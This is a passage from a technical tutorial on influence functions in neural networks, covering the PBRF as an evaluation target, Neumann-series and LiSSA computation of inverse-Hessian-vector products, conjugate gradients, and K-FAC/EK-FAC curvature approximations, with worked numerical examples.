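The Bregman divergence measures how far the new outputs have moved from the old ones. For squared loss, it is ½(u′ − u)². Minimising it is like training on the same inputs with the model's own predictions as labels. The PBRF therefore raises the loss on z while keeping the other outputs and the parameters close to where they were.

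At ε = 0, the present parameters minimise this objective even if the original training never converged. Dᵢ has zero slope with respect to the outputs there, so its Hessian has no residual R. Dᵢ also has the same output curvature as the original loss, so the Hessian of the whole objective is exactly G + λI. The argument from the previous section then gives a first-order change of −ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ), which is the damped influence estimate.

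In the five-label example, stopping training early at θ = 2.5 gave a relabelling estimate of 1.5, while retraining gives 1.0. The difference of 0.5 is the effect of longer training, which would have moved θ from 2.5 to 2.0 even without the correction. The PBRF excludes this effect, so without damping it gives exactly 1.5.

Bae and colleagues measured how well influence estimates predicted the change in test loss after a removal. In a fully connected network, the estimates had a correlation of 0.03 with leave-one-out retraining and 0.97 with the PBRF. Across five architectures trained on handwritten digits, correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from the original starting point, and from 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF. Rank correlations with the PBRF were less uniform and fell to 0.52 for one convolutional network. Estimates that used the true Hessian matched the PBRF nearly as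 well, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.98 on four data sets, so the agreement does not depend on using G.

They also continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. This cancels the effect of longer training, as in the five-label case. The difference had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they only continued training without the example.

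### Whether the PBRF is a useful target

The PBRF does not predict how a model retrained on corrected data will behave, which is what someone planning to retrain wants to know. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the PBRF but acknowledge that they did not test how well the PBRF captures training, and they expected it to miss large reorganisations of a network's internal representations. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also evaluates estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF instead of retraining. Such tests can show that an algorithm computes the damped estimate correctly, but they cannot show that λ is well chosen, because λ is part of the PBRF's definition.

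Bae and colleagues reply that many uses of influence functions don't need exact retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a set of about 6,000 handwritten digits, then ranked the examples by self-influence, the estimated effect of each example on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions performed similarly. The test shows that a method can find wrong labels without predicting the retrained model. It doesn't show that influence functions beat rankings that take less compute, such as one by training loss, because the only baseline was checking in random order, which would find about 20% of the wrong labels.

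The PBRF may be a better target than retraining for someone who wants to repair a model's weights directly, because retraining can change many predictions unrelated to the corrected label, while the PBRF penalises such changes.

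## Computing the product with a Neumann series

After choosing the matrix G + λI, we need to compute (G + λI)⁻¹v, where v is the gradient of the query. The Neumann series does this by repeatedly multiplying by G + λI itself.

### From the geometric series to an iteration

In the geometric series, the powers of 1 − a add up to 1/a. With a = 0.5, the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … approaches 2. To get the matrix version, let M = I − A and multiply the first K powers of M by A, which equals I − M. All the intermediate powers cancel:

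$$(I-M)\,(I+M+M^2+\dots+M^{K-1}) = I-M^K$$

If Mᴷ shrinks to zero as K grows, the sum of the powers approaches A⁻¹. This happens when every eigenvalue of M lies strictly between −1 and 1.

The eigenvalues of G + λI can be in the thousands, so one first multiplies the matrix by a small positive number α, the step size. Setting A = α(G + λI) and applying both sides to v gives

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\big(I-\alpha(G+\lambda I)\big)^j\,v$$

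There is no need to compute the powers. One starts from v₀ = 0 and repeats

$$v_{k+1} = v_k - \alpha(G+\lambda I)\,v_k + v$$

After K steps, v_K is the sum of the first K terms, and αv_K approximates the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Many implementations start from v₀ = v, so their v_K is the sum of the first K + 1 terms.

In a direction where G has curvature σ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α(σ + λ). The iteration converges if α is below 2/(σ_max + λ), where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of G. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues give the stricter bound

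$$\alpha < \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}+\lambda}$$

which keeps every multiplier between 0 and 1, so that the error shrinks without changing sign.

The iteration is also gradient descent on a quadratic function. Let r_k = αv_k. Multiplying the iteration by α turns it into

$$r_{k+1} = r_k - \alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)\,r_k - v\big]$$

Each step of the Neumann series is a gradient descent step on ½rᵀ(G + λI)r − rᵀv, whose gradient is zero exactly when r = (G + λI)⁻¹v. Computing the product therefore resembles training a model, with r in place of the parameters and α as the learning rate. The direction in which the function curves most limits the step size, and the direction in which it curves least determines how many steps the descent takes.

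### Multiplying by the matrix without forming it

Each step requires the product of the curvature matrix and a vector r. For the true Hessian, this product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction r. Koh and Liang compute it with a method that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994. The method takes about as long as computing a gradient, and standard automatic differentiation software now includes it.

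The Gauss-Newton matrix is the average of JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ over the training examples, where Cᵢ is the output curvature. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the three factors to r from right to left. Jᵢr is the rate at which each output changes as the parameters move along r. It has only one number per output, so multiplying it by Cᵢ takes little computation. A backward pass then multiplies the result by Jᵢᵀ, which gives one number per parameter.

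Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, approximate Jᵢr by running the network at two nearby settings of its parameters:

$$J_i r \approx \frac{u_i(\theta+0.01\,r)-u_i(\theta-0.01\,r)}{0.02}$$

where uᵢ stands for the outputs. The whole product then takes three forward passes and one backward pass. With this method, their code can process language models with 7 billion parameters on one machine with four A100 processors.

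Take the two-parameter network from the previous section, whose output at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 is w₁w₂ = 0.25. For r = (1, 0), the two runs use w₁ = 0.51 and w₁ = 0.49 and give outputs of 0.255 and 0.245, so the rate of change is 0.5. Multiplying by the output curvature of squared loss, which is 1, leaves this unchanged. The derivatives of the output with respect to the two parameters are both 0.5, and multiplying each by 0.5 gives the product (0.25, 0.25). This is the first column of G, in which every entry is 0.25.

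### LiSSA step by step

Computing G exactly would require a pass over the whole training set at every step. LiSSA uses a small random batch instead. Naman Agarwal, Brian Bullins and Elad Hazan designed it as a method for training models, and its full name is the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. In work on influence functions, the name covers only the part that computes the inverse-Hessian-vector product:

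1. Choose the damping λ, the step size α, the batch size b, the number of steps K and the number of repeats.
2. Compute the query gradient v and set v₀ = v.
3. Draw b training examples at random and compute the product of their average curvature matrix and v_k.
4. Add λv_k to this product, multiply the sum by α, subtract the result from v_k and add v. This gives v_{k+1}.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until K steps are complete, then multiply the final vector by α.
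6. Run steps 2 to 5 again with new random batches for each repeat, and average the results.

Omitting the multiplication by α in step 5 makes every score too large by a factor of 1/α. The ranking stays the same, so the mistake is easy to miss until someone uses the scores to predict a change in loss or to update the weights. Some implementations avoid the problem by adding αv instead of v at each step. Names for the settings also vary. Wang, Deng and colleagues call the reciprocal of the step size "scaling", so their default scaling of 5 means α = 0.2.

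*FastIF* (2020), a paper on speeding up influence functions, describes the repeats in step 6 as independent, so they can run on separate processors. For their logistic regression on the ten digits, Koh and Liang used 10 repeats of 5,000 steps, with one training example per step. This took 50,000 products, fewer than the 55,000 examples in the training set. A single repeat gave noisier scores but still identified the most influential examples.

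Each step takes time on the order of bp for a model with p parameters. Zhu and Cangelosi put the memory at order p, whereas *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) puts it at order bp. The lower figure is achievable by processing the examples in a batch one at a time and adding up their products. For Jørgensen and colleagues' X-ray network, each vector takes only 44 megabytes. A complete run takes time on the order of Kbp per repeat, and each new query needs its own run.

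### A steep direction and a flat one

Suppose G has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and λ = 0.001. The damped eigenvalues are 1.001 and 0.002. If v is 1 in both directions, the exact product is 0.999 in the steep direction and 500 in the flat one. With α = 0.9 and exact curvature at every step, the iteration gives these values:

| Steps | Steep direction (exact: 0.999) | Flat direction (exact: 500) | Share of the exact value in the flat direction |
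|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 8.9 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.999 | 82.4 | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 417.5 | 83.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.999 | 499.9 | over 99.9% |

Each step multiplies the error by 0.0991 in the steep direction and by 0.9982 in the flat one. A larger α would shrink the error faster in the flat direction, but if α exceeds about 2, the iteration diverges in the steep direction. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues reduce this imbalance by using EK-FAC as a preconditioner.

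Stopping the series early can change the ranking of the training examples. Suppose one example has the gradient (10, 0) and another has (0, 0.05). Their exact influence scores are 9.99 and 25, so the second should rank higher. After 100 steps, the scores are 9.99 and 4.1, so the first example incorrectly ranks higher. The ranking is correct after 1,000 steps, when the scores are 9.99 and 20.9.

### The truncation error

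The cancellation that produced the series also gives the exact error after K steps:

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v-\alpha v_K = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(I-\alpha(G+\lambda I)\big)^K v$$

In a direction with curvature σ, the missing share of the exact value is (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴷ. This share is largest where σ = 0. If α satisfies the stricter bound, the length of the error is therefore at most

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lambda}\,(1-\alpha\lambda)^K$$

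Zhu and Cangelosi derive an equivalent bound by summing the terms the iteration leaves out. *IF-CPS* (2026), which applies influence functions to cyber-physical systems, multiplies the bound by the length of the training gradient to extend it to the influence score.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that v lies entirely in directions with no curvature. In the two-direction example, it allows an error of 575 after 1,000 steps, but the actual error is 82.5. The bound is still useful for planning how many steps to run. Bringing (1 − αλ)ᴷ down to 1% takes about 4.6/(αλ) steps, which is 5,100 for α = 0.9 and λ = 0.001. Raising λ to 0.01 would cut this to 510 steps, but the series would then estimate a more heavily damped quantity.

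*IF-CPS* notes that a uniform error affects the ranking of training examples less than it affects their scores. But the truncation error is concentrated in the flat directions, which is why the two training examples above swapped ranks.

### Why stopping early acts like damping

Stopping after K steps multiplies the gradient in each direction by

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha s)^K}{s} \approx \frac{1-e^{-\alpha K s}}{s}$$

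where s = σ + λ is the damped curvature. If αKs is large, the exponential vanishes and the multiplier is 1/s, as it should be. If αKs is small, the multiplier is close to αK, however flat the direction is. The simpler expression

$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1}{\alpha K}}$$

has the same two limits. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that stopping after K steps is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αK) to λ. SOURCE's damping value, 1/(ηK), has the same form for the same reason.

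In the two-direction example, 100 steps add damping of 1/90, or 0.011, which is 11 times the chosen λ. For the flat direction, the approximation predicts 76 and the iteration gives 82. After 1,000 steps, the approximation predicts 321 and the iteration gives 417. After 5,000 steps, the values are 450 and 500. For flat directions, the approximation is always too low, by at most about 23%. The error is largest when αKs is close to 1.8, as it is for the flat direction after 1,000 steps. The formula is accurate enough to show whether the damping from early stopping outweighs λ, but not to correct the result.

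By this measure, common settings add a lot of damping. Wang, Deng and colleagues list defaults of λ = 0.001, α = 0.2 and 1,000 steps, which add damping of 0.005, five times λ. *FT-NCFM* (2025), a method for selecting training data for robot-control models, uses λ = 0.01 and reports diminishing returns in accuracy beyond 50 steps. Even with a step size of 1, stopping after 50 steps would add damping of 0.02, twice λ. The returns may diminish only because the steep directions have converged and the flat ones are changing too slowly to notice.

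### How the iteration fails

If α is too large, the iteration diverges. For example, in a direction with damped curvature 3, a step size of 0.9 multiplies the error by −1.7 at every step, so the error changes sign and grows by 70% each time. The values soon overflow, which makes the failure easy to notice.

A negative eigenvalue makes the series diverge at any step size. At w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the true Hessian of the two-parameter network has an eigenvalue of −0.25. With λ = 0.01 and α = 1, the multiplier in that direction is 1.24, so the error grows by a factor of about two billion in 100 steps. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this problem.

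Small batches can make the iteration diverge even when α satisfies the bound. Ignoring damping, suppose there are 100 training examples, and each has curvature 100 along its own direction and none along the other 99. The average curvature in each direction is then 1, so α = 0.9 satisfies the bound. But if each step uses one example, the error in a given direction stays the same in 99% of steps and is multiplied by −89 in the other 1%, which is about ten times in 1,000 steps.

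The average multiplier in this example is only 0.1, so the average over all possible runs converges, but almost every individual run diverges. Averaging ten repeats does not help. With b examples per step, the average squared multiplier is 0.01 + 80/b, which is below 1 only when b is at least 81. Klochkov and Liu prove that individual runs can also diverge in a logistic regression while the average converges.

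Koh and Liang could use single examples because they scaled the loss so that no individual example had curvature above 1. In the 100-direction case, this scaling would mean a step size of 0.01. The run would need 90 times as many steps, but each would process one example instead of 82 or more, so the total work would be similar.

Slow convergence is harder to notice. A natural rule is to stop once a step changes the result by less than some threshold, such as 0.1%. In the two-direction example, this rule stops the run after about 570 steps, when the component along the flat direction has reached 64% of its exact value.

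Changing the step size α is a better test, because a converged result does not depend on it. Halving α to 0.45 while keeping 1,000 steps lowers the value in the flat direction from 417 to 297, so the run was too short. Another test is to multiply the final result by G + λI, computed on a large fresh batch, and compare the product with v. After 1,000 steps at the original α, the product would fall short of v by 16.5% in the flat direction.

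Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tried step sizes from 1 down to 0.00001 in powers of ten and found that the LDS depended strongly on the choice. The best value was 1 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 0.1 for one trained on clothing images and 0.01 for one trained on colour photographs.

### Choosing the settings from the curvature

Klochkov and Liu replace trial and error with rules based on two properties of G: its largest eigenvalue and its trace, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. They recommend

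$$\alpha=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}+\lambda},\qquad b\ \ge\ \frac{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(G)}{\sigma_{\max}},\qquad K=\frac{2}{\alpha\lambda}$$

The factor of 2 in the batch rule allows for gradients that vary more in size than the theory assumes. In the 100-direction case, the rule gives a batch of 200, above the minimum of 82. The number of steps leaves an error of about 13.5% (e⁻²) in directions without curvature, so accurate magnitudes require more steps.

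Klochkov and Liu estimate both properties using only matrix-vector products. For the trace, they draw random vectors g, compute gᵀGg for each and average the results. For the largest eigenvalue, they use random vectors to compress G into a much smaller matrix with nearly the same largest eigenvalue. They need to do this only once per model. The table gives their results for four models with λ = 5.

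| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| OPT (text) | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 (text) | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral (text) | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

The batch requirement is easy to meet for language models because a single training sequence usually contains several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). But meeting the minimum only prevents divergence. Some sampling error remains no matter how many steps one takes, and a larger batch reduces it.

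Klochkov and Liu tested the batch rule on ResNet-18 by running LiSSA for 1,000 steps with batches of 200, 100 and 10 images. They averaged ten runs for the 10-image batches so that they used as much data as the 100-image batches. The scores still converged more slowly with 10 images than with 100 or 200.

The step counts in the table are small because the damping is heavy. Klochkov and Liu chose λ = 5 for demonstration, and with λ = 0.01 the same rule would require a million steps for Mistral. The average eigenvalue of Mistral's G is about 0.00008, so at most about 115,000 of its 7 billion directions can have curvature above 5. In nearly all the others, the damped inverse roughly divides the gradient by 5. Klochkov and Liu suggest LiSSA as a baseline for checking methods that need less compute, not necessarily as the main method for large models.

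### Choosing more representative examples

Choosing the examples more carefully can also reduce batch noise. In *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024) attribute LiSSA's unreliable results to random sampling. One of their methods draws a fixed number of examples from each class, favouring those for which the model gives that class a high probability. Another groups the training examples by their internal features in the network and takes those nearest the centre of each group.

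They tested these methods by using influence functions to make an image classifier forget one of its ten classes. The score combined how completely the model forgot that class with how well it still recognised the others. Random sampling needed 1,300 examples to reach its best score. Sampling by predicted probability reached the same score with 900 examples and saved 17% of the computing time. Taking the examples nearest the group centres needed 1,100 and saved 30%. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

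These savings are moderate, and the methods introduce a bias. Uniform random batches give the right curvature matrix on average, but a sample that favours typical examples does not, unless one reweights the examples to compensate. Without reweighting, more steps will converge to the wrong inverse. This matters for label correction because such a sample leaves out examples far from the centre of any group, which may contribute much of the curvature in unusual directions. The forgetting test does not measure this error because it scores the edited model, not the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

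### Why conjugate gradients need the full data set

Conjugate gradients, the usual iterative method for large systems of linear equations whose matrix has positive eigenvalues, minimise the same quadratic function in far fewer steps. The method chooses each direction so that moving along it does not undo earlier progress. It would solve the two-direction example exactly in two steps, while the Neumann series needs thousands. With p parameters it needs at most p steps in exact arithmetic, and Koh and Liang note that far fewer usually give a good approximation.

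Conjugate gradient is less common for influence functions because, as Grosse and colleagues explain, it is inherently a full-batch method. It computes each direction and step length from the earlier ones, which requires the matrix to stay the same. A new random batch changes the matrix, and the directions then lose the property that makes the method fast. LiSSA tolerates such changes better because each step follows the same simple rule.

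Each conjugate-gradient step on the full data set requires a lot of computation. For Koh and Liang's digit classifier, one step takes 55,000 single-example products, more than the 50,000 in their entire LiSSA run. They still used conjugate gradients to compute the exact reference values for that model. Running the method on a fixed subset of the data keeps the matrix constant, but the answer is then exact only for that subset's curvature. More steps cannot remove the difference from the full-data answer.

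## Computing the product with EK-FAC

EK-FAC replaces G with an approximation that is easy to invert directly. Fitting the approximation takes two passes over the training data. Every later query can then reuse it, whereas LiSSA needs a separate run for each query.

EK-FAC refines K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC as a way to train networks faster. People have since used it to prune and merge networks, according to the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025).

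### Keeping only the curvature within each layer

Both methods discard the entries of G that link weights in different layers. This leaves one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately. The influence score is then a sum with one term per layer, which also shows how much each layer contributes.

Martens and Grosse first approximated the links between layers too, but they knew of no efficient general way to invert the resulting matrix. They argue that dropping these links does limited harm to the inverse. Each entry of the inverse depends on how much one weight's gradient helps to predict another's when all the other gradients are known. The most useful gradients are probably those in the same layer, followed by those in neighbouring layers.

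Ignoring the links between layers can still cause serious errors. In the two-parameter network from earlier, each parameter is its own layer and every entry of G is 0.25. Without the links, G has 0.25 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With λ = 0.01, the approximation multiplies every gradient by 1/0.26, or 3.85. The correct multiplier is 1.96 in the direction where both parameters rise by the same amount, and 100 in the direction where one rises as the other falls by the same amount. The second direction is flat only because the changes to the two layers cancel out. The approximation treats the layers separately, so it gives this direction a curvature of 0.25 instead of 0.

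Hong and colleagues cite a proof that the links shrink relative to the blocks as the number of output classes grows. This is encouraging for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens. However, the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, and only at their random starting parameters.

### Splitting a layer's gradient into activations and output gradients

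A fully connected layer takes M input activations a, multiplies them by a weight matrix W with P rows and M columns, and produces P outputs s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The weight in row i and column j multiplies aⱼ and adds the result to sᵢ, so its gradient is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient for the whole layer is therefore the matrix D = gaᵀ. If a = (1, 2) and g = (3, −1), then

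$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but 8,192 numbers determine the whole gradient for one example.

The curvature entry for two weights is the average product of their gradients, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC splits this average in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i a_j)(g_k a_l)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(a_j a_l)(g_i g_k)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_j a_l]\;\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]$$

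The split is exact if the activations are statistically independent of the output gradients. The layer's block can then be computed from two small matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] for the activations and S = E[ggᵀ] for the output gradients. Both are covariance matrices computed without subtracting the means.

Activations and output gradients are rarely independent. In the spam filter, the activations are word counts, and the average squared output gradient for an email is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of spam. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. If a word occurs mainly in emails for which p is close to 0 or 1, its activation is large mostly when the output gradient is small. K-FAC then overestimates the curvature for that word's weight.

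Martens and Grosse call the split a "major approximation" and don't expect it to be exact under any realistic assumptions. They show that the error depends on higher-order cumulants, which measure interactions that means and covariances miss and are zero for Gaussian variables. In a small network trained on digits, the total error over the middle four layers was 2,894, fairly close to the upper bound of 4,135 calculated from the cumulants. Neither number measures the error relative to the curvature itself. To assess that, they compared the two matrices visually and found that K-FAC reproduced the "coarse structure".

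### Inverting a block through its Kronecker factors

The Kronecker product A ⊗ S replaces each entry of A with that entry multiplied by the whole matrix S. For two 2-by-2 matrices, it is a 4-by-4 matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \otimes \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 & 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

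If one stacks the columns of each gradient matrix into a single vector, K-FAC's approximation of the layer's block is A ⊗ S. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so only the two small matrices need inverting. The large matrix never has to be formed either. If V is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged like W, the product is

$$S^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}$$

We can use the two matrices above, with V as the gradient matrix from the earlier example. Multiplying V by S⁻¹ divides its first row by 3 and gives rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Multiplying by A⁻¹ then gives rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). To check this result, we stack its columns to get (0, 0, 1, −1). Multiplying this vector by the 4-by-4 matrix gives (3, −1, 6, −2), which is V with its columns stacked.

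Damping complicates the inversion because adding a multiple of the identity breaks the Kronecker structure, as *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) points out. A and S each have eigenvalues 3 and 1, and the eigenvalues of A ⊗ S are the products of one from each, which are 9, 3, 3 and 1. With λ = 1 they become 10, 4, 4 and 2, and no two pairs of numbers have those four products. Inverting two small matrices and taking their Kronecker product therefore no longer gives the inverse. Adding damping to A and S separately keeps the structure, but it adds more damping in some directions than in others.

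Eigendecomposing both factors solves this problem. The decompositions are A = Q_A Λ_A Q_Aᵀ and S = Q_S Λ_S Q_Sᵀ, where the columns of each Q are eigenvectors and each Λ is diagonal. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are the columns of Q_A ⊗ Q_S. Damping leaves these eigenvectors unchanged and adds λ to every eigenvalue, so one can rotate the gradient into the eigenvector basis, divide each entry by its damped eigenvalue and rotate back.

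### Replacing the eigenvalues with measured ones

Once the calculation uses eigenvectors, the eigenvalues no longer have to be products. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keep K-FAC's eigenvectors but measure the curvature along each one directly. They project the gradient of each example onto the eigenvector, square the result and average over the examples. In matrix form, the corrected eigenvalues are

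$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_S^{\top} D\, Q_A\big)_{ij}^{2}\Big]$$

This is EK-FAC, where the E stands for "eigenvalue-corrected".

Suppose a layer has one weight, and its activation and output gradient are both 2 in half of the cases and both 0 in the other half. The average squared activation and the average squared output gradient are both 2, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 2 × 2 = 4. The gradient of the weight is 4 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest, so its average square is 8. EK-FAC measures this average directly, which gives the correct curvature of 8. Without damping, K-FAC would make this weight's contribution to every influence score twice as large as it should be.

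K-FAC can also overestimate the curvature. Suppose the activation is 2 when the output gradient is 0, and 0 when the output gradient is 2. K-FAC still estimates a curvature of 4, but the weight's gradient is always zero, so the true curvature is 0. With λ = 0.01, K-FAC multiplies the query gradient by about 0.25 instead of 100.

George and colleagues prove that, with the eigenvectors fixed, these eigenvalues bring the approximation as close as possible to the true block. They measure closeness by the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. Rotating both matrices into the eigenvector coordinates preserves this distance and makes the approximation diagonal. The eigenvalues then affect only the diagonal errors, and the measured values reduce those to zero. EK-FAC is therefore always at least as close to the true block as K-FAC.

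As George and colleagues note, the proof doesn't guarantee a better inverse-Hessian-vector product. The Frobenius norm gives an error of 0.001 the same weight in every direction. Such an error is harmless in a direction with high curvature, but in a direction where the damped curvature is 0.001, it can halve that component of the product.

### What one layer requires

For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the savings are enormous. The table assumes four bytes per number.

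| Stored item | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's weights | 16.8 million | 67 megabytes |
| The full curvature block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1,126 terabytes |
| K-FAC: A and S | 33.6 million | 134 megabytes |
| EK-FAC: Q_A, Q_S and the measured eigenvalues | 50.3 million | 201 megabytes |

EK-FAC stores M/P + P/M + 1 numbers for each weight. This is 3 for a square layer and 5.25 for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs.

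Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of M³ + P³ operations, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ for the square layer. Inverting the full block would take on the order of 5 × 10²¹. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, ignoring constant factors, finding the eigenvectors takes about a millisecond, while inverting the full block would take about a year and a half. For networks whose layers all have the same width, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues give the time for the eigenvector step as order p^{3/2} and the memory as order p, where p is the total number of parameters.

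### The damped solve step by step

For each layer, EK-FAC approximates the damped product by

$$Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^{\top}\,V\,Q_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^{\top}$$

where the division is entry by entry and λ is added to every entry of Λ. The full procedure is:

1. Choose the layers to include and the damping λ.
2. Make a first pass over the training data. For each input, run the model, draw a label from its predicted probabilities and compute the gradient of the loss on that label. At each chosen layer, add aaᵀ and ggᵀ to running totals.
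3. Divide the totals by the number of examples to get A and S, and compute their eigenvectors Q_A and Q_S.
4. Make a second pass, drawing labels in the same way. For each example, compute the layer's gradient D, rotate it to Q_SᵀDQ_A and square every entry. Average the squares to get Λ.
5. For each query, compute the gradient V of the measured output at each layer and apply the formula above.
6. Compute the gradient of each training example under its recorded label. Take its dot product with the result of step 5 at each layer, and add up the layers.

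Steps 2 to 4 are necessary only once per model. The second pass must follow the first because the projections require the finished eigenvectors.

Steps 2 and 4 need labels drawn from the model to compute the curvature, while step 6 needs the recorded labels, including any wrong ones, to compute the training gradients. George and colleagues wrote their pseudocode for training networks, and it uses recorded labels throughout. Copying it here would produce the empirical Fisher matrix, which understates the influence of wrong labels.

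Another mistake is to square a batch's average gradient in step 4 instead of averaging the squared individual gradients. Gradients for independently drawn labels mostly cancel when averaged, so with 32 examples per batch, the measured eigenvalues would be about 32 times too small and the damping would be too strong relative to them.

### What the correction cannot repair

EK-FAC changes the eigenvalues but keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, which may be wrong. Suppose a layer has one input and two outputs, and therefore two weights. In half of the cases the activation is 3 and the output gradient is (2, 1). In the other half the activation is 1 and the output gradient is (2, −1). The true curvature block and both approximations are

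$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 8 \\ 8 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{K-FAC}} = G_{\text{EK-FAC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

K-FAC computes zero correlation between the two output gradients, because they have the same sign in half the cases and opposite signs in the other half. It therefore uses the two weight axes as its eigenvectors. But the cases with equal signs have the larger activation and contribute nine times as much curvature, so the true eigenvectors are tilted away from those axes. The measured eigenvalues, 20 and 5, are the same as K-FAC's, so the correction changes nothing.

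The effect on the product depends on the query. Without damping, a query gradient of (2, −1) should give (0.5, −1), but EK-FAC gives (0.1, −0.2), which is five times too small. A query gradient of (2, 1) should give (0.056, 0.111), and EK-FAC gives (0.1, 0.2), which is 1.8 times too large.

Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound for EK-FAC by assuming that the true matrix and its approximation have the same eigenvectors, so the bound depends only on errors in the eigenvalues. But if the eigenvectors were right, the only error in the measured eigenvalues would come from sampling. The bound can also fail when the eigenvectors are wrong. In the two-weight example, the true eigenvalues are about 23.5 and 1.5, so without damping the bound limits the error to at most 0.45 times the length of the query gradient, but the actual error can reach 0.48 times that length. Their conclusion that EK-FAC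 is significantly more accurate than LiSSA for large models therefore does not follow from the bound.

George and colleagues checked K-FAC's eigenvectors on 250 weights in the second layer of a small network trained on handwritten digits. The gradients were far less correlated in the eigenvector coordinates than in the original ones, so the diagonal form fitted much better there. This supports the choice of eigenvectors, but only for part of one layer in a network much smaller than the ones people now use EK-FAC on.

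Estimating A, S and Λ from more data makes them less noisy but does not remove these errors. In the two-weight example, the approximation still converges to the same wrong matrix. EK-FAC also omits the links between layers however much data it uses. Restoring them requires a method that multiplies by G itself, such as ASTRA, which adds Neumann iterations to EK-FAC.

### Convolutions and transformers

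K-FAC's split relies on the gradient being the product of one activation vector and one output gradient. This fails when a layer uses the same weights more than once for each example. A convolutional layer applies its filter at many positions in an image, and a transformer applies its weights to every token in a text. The gradient for one example is then a sum:

$$D = \sum_{t} g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

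where t runs over the positions or tokens. The curvature now also depends on how the terms for different positions are related. If the gradients for T tokens are independent and average zero, the curvature is T times that of a single token. If they are identical, it is T² times as large. For a text of 512 tokens, the two cases differ by a factor of 512, and one direction in the weights may be close to the first case while another is close to the second.

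K-FAC needs extra assumptions to handle convolutional layers. For the convolutional networks in their experiments, George and colleagues assumed that activations at different positions are uncorrelated. This is a strong assumption because neighbouring patches of an image usually look alike. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues report that EK-FAC tends to perform poorly on convolutional networks.

For transformers, the usual approach computes A and S as if the tokens were independent, then uses the exact summed gradient D for each text when measuring Λ, so only the eigenvalues include the correlations between tokens. In both passes, the model's input is the real text. The label at each position is a token sampled from the model's prediction there, but this token does not replace the next one in the input. The loss must be summed over the tokens, because averaging it would break the equality between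 G and the Fisher matrix.

Most applications include only some of a transformer's layers, often the MLP layers, which are fully connected layers that process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted EK-FAC to the MLP layers of four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using the full fine-tuning data set for the statistics. The resulting score treats the attention layers' weights and the token embeddings as fixed, so it will miss an example that affects the query mainly by changing which earlier words the model attends to.

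### Software

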